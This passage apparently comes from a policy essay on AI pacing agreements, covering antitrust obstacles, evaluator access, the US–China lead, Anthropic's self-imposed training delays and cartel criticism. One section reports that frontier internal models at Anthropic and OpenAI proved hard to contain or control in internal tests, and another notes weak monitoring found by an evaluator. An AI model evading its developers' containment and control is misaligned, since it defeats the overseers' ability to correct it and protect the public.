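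METR's October review shows why inside access matters. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its report, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But a company doesn't learn anything about its rivals by opening itself to evaluators. Anthropic's evaluators may reassure OpenAI, for example, while Anthropic still has to guess what OpenAI is doing. Evaluators also need permission to report a breach to a regulator or to the other companies, because rivals can't respond to a violation they don't know about.

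Antitrust law makes it harder for AI developers to commit to each other that they will limit their pace. Companies normally make a promise believable by signing a contract that a court will enforce, but courts won't enforce an illegal contract. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, a pacing agreement would be automatically illegal, whatever its benefits, if its only purpose were to restrict production. If it were part of a legitimate joint project, a court would weigh its benefits against its harm to competition.

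Good intentions are a weak defence in the first case. In 1990, the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city paid them more, even though better pay might have improved the defendants' representation. A pacing agreement would have a very different purpose, but company lawyers would have to consider the precedent.

Amodei suggested that companies might agree to limit the computing power they use for training, the kind of training they do, or the use of AI to improve AI. They could also agree on checkpoints, such as requiring a model that can break into software at a certain success rate to pass alignment tests before anyone develops it further. He asked the government to mediate or to waive antitrust restrictions for a narrow set of discussions.

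OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for an antitrust waiver to discuss safety, and said OpenAI had already been doing so with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, likewise argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Holland & Knight thinks a court would view companies more favorably if they invested together in safety research but set their own timetables. This doesn't fully answer Amodei, because joint research would leave each company as free to race as before.

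The government was suspicious of the request. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulations and an antitrust exemption together, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He was giving his personal opinion, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* shows that others were hostile too, and PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes resistance in Congress.

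A law limiting every American developer would avoid the problem and also cover companies that refused to cooperate. Amodei considers this the most effective method, but it requires Congress and the president to act, and the president had just endorsed self-regulation.

The remaining obstacle is developers that American rules would not cover. Berkowitz saw no sign that anyone in China was having similar second thoughts. Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, or Chinese projects would overtake them. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his estimate that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

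That estimate is in tension with his case for pacing. He thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger, but a lead of 6 to 12 months would allow a year at most. In Gan's model, the probability of catastrophe is still 47% under a common rule limited to a year's delay. To gain more time, the United States would have to lengthen its lead or persuade China to slow down as well.

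Amodei wants to keep American controls on chip exports while seeking cooperation with China on safety. These aims could conflict. China has little reason to accept a pace of development that preserves an American lead, especially if it expects the leader to become much stronger later. The United States might be able to offer to ease the controls in return for Chinese restraint, but Amodei wants to keep them during the talks.

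During a state visit in September, the White House announced measures to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline can help each side tell an accident from an attack, but it can't show whether the other is racing to develop AI, and the United States and the Soviet Union kept building missiles after they set one up in 1963.

Companies that publish their models for anyone to download are outsiders too. A government can stop a company from offering a model online, but it can't recall copies that people already have. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reported in November that the Chinese company Tencent had released a new model for people to run on their own computers. If such models can catch up when the leading companies slow down, each leader has less to gain from agreeing to slow down.

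### Anthropic slows down alone

On 24 November, five days after Anthropic listed its shares, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would protect the public from some kinds of misuse but make it harder for rivals to judge each other's progress. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

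In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and safety thresholds that developers must meet before going further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* adds that the government could block models it judged unsafe.

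He also announced several measures that Anthropic was taking alone. It had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It had paused new frontier releases until it could better detect misuse. It would also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable successors, though it could use the model for safety work during that time.

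Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial. Six weeks is nearly half the lead of a company that is three months ahead of its closest rival. The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days he wants the law to require. If a developer trained a new model every 120 days and could do no work on the next one during the wait, a 14-day wait would lengthen each cycle by 12% and a 90-day wait would lengthen it by 75%. The real effect would be smaller, because older models and human researchers could keep working.

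Amodei is willing to accept a 90-day wait if it binds everyone, but 14 days if it binds Anthropic alone, which is roughly what the theory of racing would predict. He may also want to learn from a short trial before defending a longer wait. His measures are better evidence of good faith than the posts of 12 September, because delaying means giving something up. They would be even stronger evidence if rivals could check that the delay was due to caution rather than a shortage of chips or some other problem.

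Google had not announced a similar pause. One of its executives, Logan Kilpatrick, had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Anthropic had also kept releasing stronger models after Amodei's first essay, as Punto Informatico points out. For most of the autumn, then, the companies competed much as they had before their leaders agreed that they should slow down.

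Some politicians think pacing is far too weak. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a ban on superintelligent AI, and in early December Sanders called AI a national emergency. Amodei considers a ban infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. According to Punto Informatico, an AI law has better prospects in the new Congress, which will have a Democratic majority, but Trump could veto it.

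### Safety measure or cartel

Many critics believe the leading companies want to slow down to protect themselves. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules under the protection of an antitrust waiver. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, says Amodei worries about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would have the power to stop it.

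The economic argument behind these complaints is sound. Regulation often has fixed costs, which a large company can bear more easily than a small one. Compliance that costs $50 million a year takes 0.1% of the income of a company that earns $50 billion, but half the income of one that earns $100 million. An agreed pace would also protect the leaders from a newcomer that might otherwise overtake them.

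Amodei's proposals partly answer the charge that Anthropic wants regulation only to protect itself. Anthropic's policy says that regulators should try to spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens, and a rule for frontier models need not apply to a company far from the frontier. In his second essay, Amodei also wants states to be free in most areas to pass stricter laws, and wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they follow the rules. A company seeking only protection would probably ask for the opposite. But according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a draft bill that leaked from Anthropic would have overridden much state law, so critics have some reason to compare the essay with what the company lobbies for in private.

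Others question whether the evaluators are independent. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* states that METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to Amodei's sister, the company's president. It also reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture a billion dollars over five years to evaluate it. METR takes no money from AI companies, and its severe review in October suggests these ties have not made it timid. The payments to Accenture are a more ordinary conflict of interest, the kind that arises whenever a company pays its own auditor.

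Some sceptics also suspect that AI developers warn about powerful AI to advertise it to investors. In June, Anthropic warned that AI might soon improve itself, and Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported that sceptics saw this as business strategy. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at the time. In its prospectus, it warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but companies that sell shares have a legal duty to disclose serious risks, so this is weak evidence about its motives.

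Several facts fit this suspicion poorly. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any shares, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. Altman postponed OpenAI's listing, saying the company needed to be able to make confident decisions about safety, although it was reportedly seeking at least 30 billion dollars from private investors at the time. Anthropic announced its costliest delay after its listing, when it no longer needed to attract buyers for the offering.

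Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the second essay. Investors may have concluded that a short delay would do the company little harm, or that regulation would protect its lead, as the critics allege. One morning's change in a volatile share price isn't enough to show what they thought.

A mixed motive would not make the proposal wrong. A safety agreement can slow the arrival of new products, as a cartel can, but it need not have a cartel's effect on existing ones. Regulators could exempt from antitrust law only limits on training and on AI that improves itself, and forbid the companies to discuss prices, customers or the supply of models already on sale. That would stop them from using the exemption to charge more for today's AI. Newcomers such as Cohere would still find it harder to catch up if the limits applied to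 them too.
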